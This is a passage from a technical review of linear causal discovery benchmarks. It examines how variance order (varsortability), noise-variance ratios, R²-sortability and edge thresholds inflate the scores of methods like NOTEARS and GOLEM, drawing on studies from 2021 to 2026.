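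The most detailed recent check comes from *Composable Causality*, the November 2026 toolkit paper by Muhammad Hasan Ferdous and Md Osman Gani. Reviewers' questions led them to audit their own time-series benchmark. Its reference set has nine graphs of four, six or eight variables, with some arrows running from past to present values and others connecting variables at the same moment. Varsortability among the same-moment arrows averaged 0.93, even though every noise term has variance 1 and the weights, at 0.3 to 0.8, are all below 1.

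Ferdous and Gani compared DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS, with sortnregress and with the same regression run with the variables in random order. They scored each graph by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the method found. A perfect graph has an F1 of 1.

| F1 on the linear benchmark | Raw data | Standardized data |
|---|---|---|
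| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| sortnregress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The random order scores as high as 0.79 because time already fixes the direction of every arrow from the past. Only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph connect variables at the same moment, and sorting by variance can help only with these. On raw data, DYNOTEARS scores 0.20 above the random order, and sorting by variance accounts for 0.14 of that gain. After standardization, DYNOTEARS scores only 0.03 above the random order. Its lead over the best competing discovery method shrank from 0.23 to 0.05, and retuning it for standardized data recovered less than 0.01.

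Methods that do not depend on units, including a time-series version of LiNGAM and the partial-correlation method PCMCI, had the same scores before and after. The effect on DYNOTEARS varied with the type of data. It was largest for series with seasonal cycles, where F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.46, and it disappeared when the simulation added trends that diluted the variance pattern.

In a further experiment with 1,000 time steps, larger graphs were no harder to recover from raw data. The F1 of sortnregress rose from 0.70 with four variables to 0.94 with 32, while DYNOTEARS scored 1.00 at every size. On the standardized version of the 32-variable graph, DYNOTEARS scored 0.91 and sortnregress 0.76, so the raw scores alone would have overstated how well DYNOTEARS scales. DYNOTEARS still recovered much of the structure of these sparser random graphs without help from the variances.

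Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated chains of 20 variables and gradually raised the smallest weight allowed. As varsortability rose, the SHD of the variance-sorting baseline fell. The accuracy of DirectLiNGAM and of FLOP, a recent search method based on a Gaussian likelihood score, stayed about the same. Kugler and colleagues point out that any method does well in some region of the possible models, and that a simulation's parameters determine which region the test covers.

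Other methods can beat variance sorting even when varsortability is high. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) tested a new method, GLIDE, on highly varsortable data from Erdős–Rényi graphs with 500 nodes and either 500 or 1,000 edges. GLIDE beat variance sorting in three of four cases, with an SHD up to 2.2 times lower and a rate of false edges up to eight times lower. The paper presents this as evidence that GLIDE's performance is independent of sortability. The comparison does not establish this, because a method could use the variances and still beat a baseline that uses them less well. Running GLIDE on both raw and rescaled data would test this more directly.

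Sorting by variance can also fail to recover the graph when the order is perfect. Ferdous and Gani applied their audit to an older generator of their own, whose equations contain sines, squares and cubes, as well as trends that grow steeper from one variable to the next. The trends alone raised varsortability to 1.00. But sortnregress reached an F1 of only 0.14, compared with 0.11 for a random order, because linear regression could not identify the true parents.

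## The dispute over why rescaling defeats the methods, 2021 to 2025

Researchers agree that NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM (GOLEM-EV) become far less accurate on standardized data, but they disagree about why. Reisach and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the loss of the variance order. Critics replied that standardizing also makes the noise variances very unequal, so a method that assumes equal noise variances should be expected to fail.

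### The first gradient steps

NOTEARS and GOLEM normally start with every edge weight at zero and change each weight according to how fast doing so would reduce the loss. For squared error, this rate for i → j is the covariance between X_i and the current residual of X_j, the part of X_j that the current weights leave unexplained. At the start, the residual of X_j is X_j itself, so the rate is the same for i → j and j → i.

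The pushes differ from the next step on. In the earlier example where A causes B with weight 1.5, the variances are 1 and 3.25 and the covariance is 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, both weights move from 0 to 0.15. The push on A → B is then 1.5 − 0.15 × 1 = 1.35, while the push on B → A is 1.5 − 0.15 × 3.25, or about 1.01. The edge into the higher-variance variable, which here is the causal edge, grows faster. Reisach and colleagues observed the same tendency in larger graphs.

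The acyclicity penalty can make this small lead permanent. For two variables with positive weights a and b in opposite directions, the derivative of h = 2cosh(ab) − 2 with respect to b is 2a sinh(ab). The penalty therefore pushes each weight down in proportion to the size of the other, so the smaller one shrinks faster. Reisach and colleagues suggest that an early lead for one edge may be enough to make its reverse disappear.

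The unequal-variance version, GOLEM-NV, starts with a push in the opposite direction because its likelihood divides the push on i → j by the residual variance of X_j. In the example, the first push is 1.5/3.25 = 0.46 on A → B and 1.5/1 = 1.5 on B → A, so the edge into the lower-variance variable grows faster. That edge points the wrong way when variances rise along the causal order. On standardized data both pushes are 0.83, and the bias disappears. This would explain why standardizing hurt GOLEM-EV but helped GOLEM-NV in the 2021 experiments, where both started from an empty graph.

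Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first steps dominate, but they call this a conjecture because the optimizer, the fit, the constraint and the penalties all interact later on. Their results also suggest that the drop in accuracy does not require gradients, since it occurred with their greedy search, MSE-GDS, too. The gradient explanation is most useful for GOLEM-NV, because that method's likelihood does not depend on units and so cannot by itself explain a change in accuracy.

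### A counterexample with three variables

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, challenged the 2021 explanation. Ng and Zhang had also worked on GOLEM. They restated the explanation as a general claim, that NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV perform well when varsortability is high, and accepted it for two variables. With three variables it can fail. With the variables renamed in causal order, their example is

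A = N_A, B = ½A + N_B, C = A + ½B + N_C,

with noise variances of ½, 1 and ½. The variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.125 and 1.531, so varsortability is 1. But a graph with the arrow between B and C reversed has a lower squared error.

| Variance left unexplained | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Graph with C → B | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 1.917 |

A is a parent of both B and C in either graph, so the direction that squared error selects for the remaining arrow depends on how much B and C vary once A is held fixed. The variance of B is then 1, and that of C is ¼ × 1 + ½ = 0.75. Because variance falls from cause to effect, squared error selects the wrong direction, as it would for an isolated pair with these variances. The overall variances rise from B to C only because A contributes more to C.

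Ng and colleagues simulated the example 100 times with a million samples each. NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search for the lowest squared error returned the wrong graph every time. Two of this graph's three arrows are right and its SHD is 1, so the paper overstates the error when it describes the graph as completely incorrect.

Two propositions show that such cases do not depend on finely tuned parameters. One states that, for three or more variables, a set of parameters with nonzero volume gives both a varsortability of 1 and a wrong graph with a lower squared error than the true one. One example for each number of variables is enough to prove this, because both conditions are strict inequalities between continuous functions and so still hold after any small enough change to the parameters.

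The other proposition shows that squared error can also identify the true graph when varsortability is low. In a chain of four variables with weights 2, ½ and ½ and noise variances of 1, the variables have variances of 1, 5, 2.25 and 1.56. From start to end, variance rises on the three paths that begin at the first variable and falls on the other three, so varsortability is 0.5. Squared error still has its minimum at the true graph because the noise variances are equal. In longer chains of this kind, varsortability is 2/d, which approaches zero as the number of variables d grows.

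High varsortability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for recovering the graph by minimizing squared error. This refutes the general claim, but the 2021 paper was mainly about the usual simulations. A set of parameters with nonzero volume can still be very small, and the propositions do not establish how often the usual simulations draw parameters from it.

### Unequal noise as an alternative explanation

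Ng and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on another theorem by Loh and Bühlmann. Let r be the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. With unlimited data, squared error has its minimum at the true graph if

r < 1 + ξ/d,

where ξ is the difference in score between the true graph and the next best one. Equal noise variances, with r = 1, always meet the condition. Otherwise it is strict: in a graph of 50 variables, a gap of 5 guarantees success only if the noise variances differ by less than 10 percent.

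Standardizing divides each noise variance by the variance of its variable. In the chain with weights of 1.5, where the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.31, the noise variances change from 1 each to 1, 0.31 and 0.12, so the noise ratio rises from 1 to 8.3. Ng and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1,000 random graphs whose noise variances were equal before standardization. For graphs with 50 nodes and an average degree of 4, one of the 2021 settings, the ratio averaged about 2,079. It grew roughly exponentially with the degree.

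They also raised the noise ratio from 1 to 1,024 without standardizing the data. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV became less accurate on graphs of 15 and 50 variables. A greedy search and an exact search for the lowest squared error also became less accurate on the 15-variable graphs. The exact search cannot get stuck in a local optimum, so the score must be partly responsible for the drop in accuracy.

This evidence does not rule out the variance order as a cause. Drawing noise variances from a wide range probably also disturbs the order of the variables' variances, which the experiment did not hold fixed. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a method may still work when the condition fails. NOTEARS did very well on the raw data in the 2021 experiments, even though noise ratios of up to 16 were probably far outside the theorem's guarantee.

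The two explanations also overlap, because the accumulation of variance that makes sorting work makes the noise very unequal after standardization. If all noise variances are equal before standardization, the noise ratio afterwards equals the largest original variance of any variable divided by the smallest. The figure of 2,079 therefore measures how widely the variances spread in the raw data.

Varsortability and the noise ratio are still different properties, because varsortability depends only on the order of the variances, while the noise ratio depends on their size. With very small weights, variances can rise at every step while the noise ratio stays close to 1. For an isolated pair, standardizing always produces an exact tie in squared error, even if the noise variances remain nearly equal. This is consistent with the theorem, because ξ is then zero, but a small noise ratio does not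 break the tie.

### Where GOLEM-NV starts

Ng and colleagues also tested GOLEM-NV on data with a varsortability of 0.97. The graphs had 50 variables and about 50 edges, the noise ratio was 2, and each data set had a million samples. Here the true graph is identifiable only up to its equivalence class, so they compared equivalence classes.

| Method | SHD between equivalence classes |
|---|---|
| GOLEM-NV from an empty graph | 120.3 |
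| GOLEM-NV from the GOLEM-EV solution | 4.5 |
| GOLEM-NV from the FGES solution | 0.5 |
| PC | 1.6 |
| FGES | 0.6 |

An empty graph would have had an SHD of 50. Starting GOLEM-NV from small random weights and keeping the best-scoring of ten runs did not really improve the result, giving an SHD between 113 and 123. In a similar experiment with a noise ratio of 16, the solution from an empty start scored almost as well as the true graph, although its SHD was 121. Ng and colleagues conclude that the unequal-variance problem may have many poor local solutions with nearly optimal scores.

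Other optimizers did not solve the problem. With the unequal-variance likelihood in place of squared error, NOTEARS, DAGMA and two other gradient-based methods all had an SHD above 70 even with a million samples, compared with about 6 for PC and 5 for FGES. Replacing the acyclicity constraint did not help either.

These results explain why GOLEM-NV did well in the original GOLEM paper. The noise ratio there was at most 4, so GOLEM-EV could give GOLEM-NV a good starting graph. As the ratio grew, GOLEM-EV's solution got worse, and GOLEM-NV's results got worse with it. GOLEM-NV worked at every ratio when it started from the FGES solution, on both raw and standardized data.

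Ng and colleagues present the failure from an empty start as evidence against the 2021 explanation. But the gradient account predicts that high varsortability pushes GOLEM-NV in the wrong direction from an empty start, and Reisach and colleagues had reported that GOLEM-NV did better after standardization. The wrong initial push and the many local solutions both fit the results. The random starts do not distinguish between them because they were also close to zero.

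### Changing the noise but keeping the variance order

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the noise in a three-step experiment on NOTEARS with random graphs of 100 variables. The experiment is a secondary part of their paper, *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, which is mainly about a simulator that standardizes each variable during generation.

1. Simulate a model in the usual way and record the variance of every variable.
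2. Calculate the noise variances that the model would have after standardization.
3. Build a new model with the same graph, the recorded variances and the new noise variances, rescaling the weights into each variable to make its total variance come out right.

Varsortability stayed at 0.99 on average, but the median F1 of NOTEARS in the tuning runs fell to 0.72, from 0.96 for the original models. On fully standardized data from the same kind of graph, the median was 0.47. Unequal noise can therefore lower accuracy substantially even when the variance order is almost perfect. Ormaniec and colleagues conclude that the loss of varsortability may not be the only reason for the drop.

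The experiment doesn't support a precise split of the drop, such as about half from the noise and the rest from the lost order. Standardizing doesn't change the share of each variable's variance that comes from noise, but the new models reduce it. In the chain with weights of 1.5, noise makes up 12 percent of the variance of X₃ before and after standardization, but would make up only 1.4 percent in the corresponding new model. The new models are therefore much closer to deterministic, which may itself cause errors.

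In the same paper's tuning runs with different edge weights, accuracy on the standardized data varied widely, even though standardization sets varsortability to 0.5 in every case.

| Size of weights | NOTEARS, raw (median F1) | NOTEARS, standardized | PC, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 to 3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Varsortability is the same in all three rows, so it cannot explain the differences within the NOTEARS column for standardized data. The noise ratio could explain them, since larger weights spread the variances further apart. But PC's performance also declined, even though PC does not depend on units. Part of the trend must therefore come from something else that makes these graphs harder to recover, possibly the near-deterministic relationships that large weights create.

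Together, these experiments make it hard to defend either explanation alone. It is still unclear how much each contributes in the usual benchmarks and what role the first gradient steps play. To answer these questions, an experiment would need to vary the variance order, the noise ratio and the share of variance due to noise separately, as far as is algebraically possible.

### Extensions to larger graphs and other losses

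Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think*, extended the two-variable result to larger graphs. They prove that if variances fall from the first variable in a chain to the last, the fully reversed chain has a lower squared error than the true one. If variances rise in both directions from a variable in the middle, a fork with that variable as the common cause has a lower error than the true chain. With suitable scaling, a graph with a collider and an extra edge can also have a lower error, even though it is outside the true chain's equivalence class.

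According to a more general proposition, a graph whose arrows all point from lower to higher variance has the lowest squared error in its equivalence class. The example from Ng and colleagues is a counterexample. Its two triangles belong to the same class, and all the arrows in the true triangle point towards higher variance, but the other triangle has the lower error.

The assumptions resolve the conflict. Seng and colleagues analyze only single chains, forks and colliders, which excludes triangles. Their proof, in the *Supplementary Material to “Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think”* (2024), calculates each regression weight as if the variable had only one parent. This is correct when a variable's parents are uncorrelated, but in the triangle C has two correlated parents. They suggest that larger graphs can be broken down into the simple structures, but this does not work when correlated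 parents share a child.

Seng and colleagues also argue that likelihood losses, including the Bayesian information criterion and the loss of the neural-network method DAG-GNN, depend on scale. Their proof treats the noise variances as fixed, which reduces a Gaussian likelihood to squared error. The conclusion does not apply to the likelihoods of methods, such as GOLEM-NV, that estimate a separate noise variance for each variable.

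### A robustness study from 2025

In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on more than 2,400 simulated data sets that violated common assumptions in eight ways. They conclude that gradient-based methods are robust to every violation except changes of scale. The table shows their results for linear methods on ten-variable ER-2 graphs. The last column gives the SID of sortnregress, the baseline that sorts by variance. Random graphs had an SID of about 60.

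| Data | NOTEARS, SHD | PC, SHD | sortnregress, SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 1.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| Missing values | 2.3 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Effects that cancel | 2.7 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Two groups with different noise | 5.5 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| Autoregressive effects | 12.2 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| Standardized | 18.0 | 12.4 | 54.5 |
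| Nonlinear effects | 19.0 | 17.1 | 39.0 |

Sorting by variance still recovered most of the causal order under the six violations where NOTEARS beat PC. It recovered much less on standardized and nonlinear data, where NOTEARS fell behind PC. The apparent robustness of NOTEARS may therefore depend on variance patterns that the six violations left largely intact. Testing each violation on standardized data as well would show how much robustness remains without those patterns.

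Yi and colleagues draw on both explanations. When effects cancel, they attribute the weaker performance of variance sorting to lower varsortability, and the weaker performance of the gradient-based methods to a noise ratio that rises from 1 to 2. Under measurement error, the added noise is proportional to each variable's variance, which rises along the causal order, so the noise also becomes more unequal.

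The study also tests nonlinear methods on rescaled data, filling a gap left in 2021. The effects were smaller and less consistent. With smooth random functions, the SHD of NOTEARS-MLP, a neural-network version of NOTEARS, rose from 12.4 to 16.1 after standardization, while that of GraN-DAG, another neural-network method, fell from 12.7 to 10.0. For linear models, Yi and colleagues cite *Likelihood-based Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) as evidence that a suitable loss can remove the dependence on scale altogether.

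### The edge threshold also reflects the simulator

Like variance, the simulator's range of edge weights can improve a benchmark score. NOTEARS deletes every edge with an estimated weight below 0.3, and the usual simulations contain no true weights between zero and 0.5. The threshold can therefore remove many false edges with little risk of removing true ones. A user with real data would not know whether such a gap exists.

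Ng and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.6 on graphs with 15 variables. With the usual weights and 100 samples, NOTEARS did best at a threshold of 0.3, where its SHD was 1.4. With a million samples, 0.2 was slightly better than 0.3, but lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised the SHD from 0.6 to 2.7. Random error is very small in samples of that size, so the threshold was probably also removing false edges left by imperfect optimization. GOLEM-EV recovered every graph even with a threshold of 0.05.

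The usual threshold of 0.3 works badly when the true weights are smaller. If they lie between 0.125 and 0.5, nearly half are below the threshold, and the method deletes those edges even if it estimates every weight correctly. With a million samples, applying the threshold increased the number of errors for all the methods tested on such graphs. Ng and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons with discrete search methods may have been unfair, because the threshold implicitly relied on prior knowledge of the weights.

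## A pattern that survives rescaling, 2023

Standardizing removes the variance order but leaves the correlations, which in the usual simulations also contain information about the causal order. In 2021 Reisach and colleagues used these correlations to guess the direction of a chain. In 2023 Reisach and colleagues described a more general pattern in the correlations and a baseline that exploits it regardless of the variables' units.

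### Guessing the direction of a chain

In the running example, the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with weights of 1.5, the correlation rises from 0.83 between X₁ and X₂ to 0.94 between X₂ and X₃. This is because X₂ gets 2.25 units of variance from X₁ and X₃ gets 7.31 from X₂, while noise adds 1 unit to each.

The 2021 rule relies on this tendency. It regresses each variable in the chain on its neighbour, once from left to right and once from right to left, and picks the direction in which the absolute coefficients tend to increase. On standardized data each coefficient equals the correlation between the two neighbours, so the rule picks the direction in which absolute correlations tend to increase.

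The table gives the share of simulated chains that the rule oriented correctly on standardized data, with 1,000 observations per chain. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Size of weights | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

Sorting by variance was right 49 to 51 percent of the time on the same data. For chains of three variables, Reisach and colleagues also applied the rule to the exact correlations instead of sample estimates, and the results hardly changed. The rule's errors therefore come mostly from chains in which the true correlations fall from cause to effect.

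The rule works only if a researcher already knows that the variables form a chain and which of them are neighbours. Extending the idea to other graphs requires a quantity that tends to rise along the causal order and that a researcher can calculate for each variable without knowing the graph.

### From causes to all other variables

One natural candidate is the fraction of a variable's variance that its causes explain. If variances rise along the causal order while the noise variances come from the same distribution for every variable, this fraction rises too, because noise makes up a shrinking share of the variance. But calculating the fraction requires knowing each variable's parents, which a discovery method is meant to find.

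Reisach and colleagues therefore regress each variable on all the others and use the fraction of variance that this regression explains, the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Var(X_t − E[X_t | all other variables]) / Var(X_t).

When a variable is regressed on all the others, the predictors include its parents. Extra predictors cannot reduce the variance explained, so R² is at least the fraction that the causes explain. Changing the units of any variable does not change R². R²-sortability replaces variance with R² in the varsortability measure, so 0.5 is again chance level.

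The two fractions differ in the running example.

| Fraction of variance explained | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the variable's causes | 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| By all other variables (R²) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

X₁ has no causes, but its effect X₂ predicts it fairly well. X₂ has the highest R² because two neighbours help predict it, while X₃ has only its parent. R² rises from X₁ to X₂ and from X₁ to X₃ but falls from X₂ to X₃, so R²-sortability is 2/3. The mismatch matters less in longer chains. In a ten-variable chain with the same weights, only the last two variables are out of order, so R²-sortability is 44/45, or 0.98.

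R² can also be a poor substitute for the fraction of a variable's variance that its causes explain. The 2023 paper constructs a model with four variables, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Every variable has variance 1, and causes explain exactly half the variance of each variable except the root. The R² values in causal order are 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.50. R²-sortability is about 0.05, so sorting by increasing R² would nearly reverse the causal order.

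Such reversals seem uncommon in the usual simulations. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with 50 nodes, sorting by R² agreed with the causal order about as well as sorting by the fraction of variance explained by causes, except when the weights were very small or the graph very sparse. In scale-free graphs, the two agreed almost perfectly in every setting.

### Why late variables become almost deterministic

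Reisach and colleagues prove that in long chains R² approaches 1 if the weights are large enough on a logarithmic scale. Consider a chain from X₀ to X_p with weights w₁ to w_p. The noise of X₀ passes through every arrow, so it alone contributes σ₀² times the product of all the squared weights to the variance of X_p. The total variance must be at least this large:

Var(X_p) ≥ σ₀² · w₁² · w₂² · … · w_p².

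The logarithm of the right-hand side is

log σ₀² + 2(log|w₁| + log|w₂| + … + log|w_p|).

If a simulator draws the weights independently from one distribution, then by the law of large numbers, the sum in brackets divided by p approaches the mean of log|W| as the chain gets longer. If that mean is positive and finite, both the sum and the variance of X_p grow without limit.

Regressing X_p on its parent alone leaves only its own noise unexplained. Its R² on all the other variables is at least as high, so

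R²(X_p) ≥ 1 − σ_p² / Var(X_p).

The usual simulators draw noise variances from a bounded range, so the noise variance stays bounded while the total variance grows along the chain. R² then tends to 1, and the last variable becomes an almost exact multiple of its parent. Standardizing does not change this, because it shrinks the noise along with everything else. Reisach and colleagues point out that relationships far down a standardized chain effectively stop following an additive noise model. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes the same effect in large graphs generally and summarizes the 2023 result as causal relationships effectively becoming deterministic.

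For weights whose absolute values are uniform between a and b, the mean is

E[log|W|] = [b(log b − 1) − a(log a − 1)] / (b − a).

This gives about 0.16 for weights in the usual range of 0.5 to 2, which meets the condition, but about −0.31 for weights between 0.5 and 1, which does not. For weights between 0.5 and 0.9 it gives −0.37, which may explain why longer chains helped the 2021 rule so little in that range.

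The condition is sufficient for R² to approach 1, but a graph can be highly R²-sortable without meeting it. If the weights lie between 0.5 and 1 and the noise standard deviations between 0.5 and 2, a squared weight averages 0.58 and a noise variance averages 1.75. Along a chain, the average variance then rises from 1.75 at the root towards a limit of 4.2, so it never diverges. Over the first few variables, however, the variance still rises and noise accounts for a shrinking share of it.

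Variables with several parents can accumulate much more variance. When weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each parent adds 0.58 times its own variance on average. Two parents together add an average of 1.17 times the variance of one parent, so the average variance grows at every step even though no weight exceeds 1.

### Sorting by R²

R²-SortnRegress differs from the variance-sorting baseline only in how it orders the variables. It regresses each variable on all the others and sorts the variables by increasing R². Ordering d variables takes d regressions, and finding the arrows takes another d − 1.

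This baseline makes mistakes on the running example even with unlimited data. It orders the variables X₁, X₃, X₂, so it draws X₁ → X₃, X₁ → X₂ and X₃ → X₂. This graph reverses one true arrow and adds a false one, for an SHD of 2. But unlike the variance-sorting baseline, this one gives the same result in any units.

The main test used 500 Erdős–Rényi and 500 scale-free graphs, each with 20 nodes and an average of two parents per node. The noise was Gaussian, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. Reisach and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from each model, standardized them, and compared the R² baseline with PC, FGES and the same regression with the variables in random order.

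The comparison favoured PC and FGES in one respect, because the researchers correctly oriented any edge those methods left undirected, provided the true graph contained it. They scored the results by SID and grouped the graphs by R²-sortability.

- On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the R² baseline beat the random order when R²-sortability was above 0.5. Near 1, it beat PC and did as well as FGES or better. Many of these graphs had values well above 0.5, but the averages in the comparison started at an R²-sortability of 0.25.
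- On scale-free graphs, the averages started at 0.65, and the R² baseline beat both PC and FGES at all but the lowest values. At very high values it came close to what variance sorting achieves on raw data.

The advantage was smaller when the researchers scored the same graphs by SHD. They infer that the R² baseline finds a good causal order but includes too many arrows, which SID does not penalize if the order is right. A researcher who cares about individual arrows would therefore have less reason to prefer the baseline to FGES.

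The paper's main text says the weights in this test had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, but an appendix gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for the same simulation, with a mean log weight of 0.16. High R²-sortability would be less surprising with the larger weights. If the main text is right, many graphs had high R²-sortability even though the mean log weight was negative.

A further test supports that conclusion whichever range is correct. With weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the mean log weight is −1.29, far below zero. R²-sortability was lower overall but generally stayed above 0.5 on scale-free graphs. On many of those graphs, the R² baseline beat every other method. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with these small weights, the baseline still beat PC when R²-sortability was close to 1, but it no longer matched FGES.

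Reisach and colleagues also varied the noise, using 30 graphs per setting and weights between 0.5 and 2. R²-sortability averaged about 0.8 in most settings, where the R² baseline had a SID similar to that of FGES and a somewhat worse SHD. When they drew the noise standard deviations from an exponential distribution, the average fell to about 0.65 and the baseline did worse. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, so a variable late in the causal order occasionally has enough noise to lower its R² substantially. DirectLiNGAM did well when the noise was non-Gaussian and poorly otherwise.

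These experiments show that R² alone can be enough to compete with established methods on standardized benchmarks, but not that other methods rely on it. FGES, for example, gives a chain and its reverse the same score, so it cannot use the pattern to choose between them. Reisach and colleagues leave open how much other algorithms benefit from the pattern, and recommend that benchmark studies report R²-sortability and the score of the R² baseline. A method's accuracy is less impressive on data with an R²-sortability of 0.95 than on data with 0.5.

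A researcher can set varsortability to a chosen value by rescaling the finished data, but changing R²-sortability requires changing the graph, the weights or the noise.

### Graph density and weights

Reisach and colleagues simulated graphs with an average of two parents per node and varied the upper limit of the weights to separate the effect of the weights from that of graph size. The mean log weight ranged from −1 to 2.5, and they simulated 50 models for each combination of graph type, weight range and size. R²-sortability was consistently higher for larger weights. It also rose with the number of variables, though more and more slowly, and its average exceeded 0.5 in every case.

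Another set of simulations varied density and weights together in graphs of 50 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, R²-sortability was high unless the weights were very small or the graph very sparse. It also seemed to drop when weights and density were both very high, but this may be a measurement artifact, because many R² values were then so close to 1 that limited samples and numerical precision could have scrambled their order. In scale-free graphs, R²-sortability was close to 1 throughout.

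Choosing small weights is therefore an unreliable way to avoid the pattern, and it also makes distant causes and effects hard to distinguish from unrelated variables. The effect of one variable on another along a path is the product of the weights on that path, which approaches zero when the path is long and the weights are small.

The results for scale-free graphs may not apply to all such graphs. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) examined denser graphs, with an average of ten neighbours per node, and found a different ranking. Erdős–Rényi graphs typically had the strongest R² pattern, while a type of scale-free graph labelled SFo typically had the weakest. The paper measured the pattern by the correlation between a variable's R² rank and its position in the order used to build the graph, so its figures are not directly comparable with R²-sortability scores.

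The direction of the arrows at the hubs may be part of the reason. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* notes that researchers usually orient scale-free graphs from nodes that joined late to nodes that joined early. The early nodes tend to become the hubs, so this convention makes the hubs common effects with many parents. They inherit a lot of variance and come late in the causal order, which favours high R²-sortability. If the hubs were common causes instead, they would come early in the order, and their many effects would still help to predict them.

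### What large weights reveal

The 2021 rule and the R² baseline rely on tendencies to guess arrow directions. Ormaniec and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under stronger assumptions, correlations in standardized data determine most of the directions exactly. Their theorem applies to linear models in which all noise variances are equal before standardization, every weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the graph is a forest, meaning that it has no loops even when arrow directions are ignored.

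The three graphs X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ and X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃, which form one equivalence class, illustrate the argument. Let α be the weight on the edge between X₁ and X₂, and β the weight on the edge between X₂ and X₃, with noise variances of 1. If the true graph is X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the squared correlations between neighbours are

ρ₁₂² = α² / (α² + 1)

ρ₂₃² = β²(α² + 1) / [β²(α² + 1) + 1].

Both have the form z/(z + 1), where z is the variance a variable inherits divided by the variance of its noise. Since z/(z + 1) increases with z, the correlation rises along the chain exactly when α² < β²(α² + 1), which is the same as

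α² / (α² + 1) < β².

The left side is always below 1, so if |β| ≥ 1, the inequality holds for any α and the correlation must rise from the first edge to the second. By symmetry, if |α| ≥ 1, the correlation in the reversed chain must rise from the edge between X₃ and X₂ to the edge between X₂ and X₁.

Suppose a researcher knows that both weights exceed 1 and observes that X₂ correlates more strongly with X₃ than with X₁. This rules out X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃. In both remaining graphs the arrow runs from X₂ to X₃, so only the direction of the edge between X₁ and X₂ is undecided.

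In the running example, all three graphs can reproduce the standardized data with equal noise variances before standardization, but they need different weights.

| Graph | Weight between X₁ and X₂ | Weight between X₂ and X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ | 1.5 | 2.70 |
| X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ | 0.52 | 2.70 |

Knowing that all weights exceed 1 excludes the reversed chain, which requires a weight of 0.52. Knowing that they fall in the usual range of 0.5 to 2 would exclude both wrong graphs, because each requires a weight of 2.70. A method designed or trained for that range and for equal noise variances could in principle identify the whole chain from standardized data.

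The general proof extends this reasoning from three variables to longer chains and then to trees. An undirected component is a connected group of edges whose direction the equivalence class does not determine. Within such a component of a forest, no variable has more than one parent, so correlations rise with every step away from the root. In a chain, the edge with the smallest correlation therefore touches the root, and all the other edges point away from that edge. If two neighbouring edges tie for the smallest correlation, the variable between them is the root and every direction is known.

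For a tree, the proof orients its longest chain in this way. Any branch attached to a variable that already has a parent must point away from that variable, because an incoming arrow would create a collider and change the equivalence class. The same steps then apply to the smaller tree that remains undirected. In the end, at most one edge in each undirected component has an unknown direction.

The theorem shows that some edge directions that the equivalence class leaves undetermined can still be identified after standardization. A lower limit on the weights makes it possible to recover nearly all the directions in a forest, even though the equal-variance theorem no longer applies directly to the rescaled data.

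The theorem's assumptions are stricter than the usual recipe. Only two thirds of weights drawn between 0.5 and 2 exceed 1. For a three-variable chain with equal noise variances and weights from that range, the inequality holds about 84 percent of the time. The 2021 rule was right 73 percent of the time in simulations that also let the noise variances differ. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the correlations and the equivalence class, which a finite sample cannot provide.

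Few benchmark graphs are forests. A forest with 20 nodes has at most 19 edges, but the graphs in the main R² test had about 40. Ormaniec and colleagues note that the argument still applies to any tree-shaped undirected component in the equivalence class of a larger graph, and that graphs become more like forests as they get sparser. For denser graphs, the evidence that standardized data reveal the causal order comes from simulations such as those with the R² baseline.

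## New ways to simulate the data, 2024 to 2026

A simulator has to generate the data differently to remove both the variance order and the R² pattern. Researchers tried two simple repairs before 2024, followed by three methods that were more thorough.

### Two earlier repairs

In 2020 Joris Mooij and co-workers drew weights between 0.5 and 1.5 in absolute value, then divided the weights on the edges into each variable by √(1 + Σw²), where the sum runs over the variable's parents. This divisor is the standard deviation the variable would have if its parents were uncorrelated and every parent and noise term had variance 1. Parents are often correlated, so the correction is approximate.

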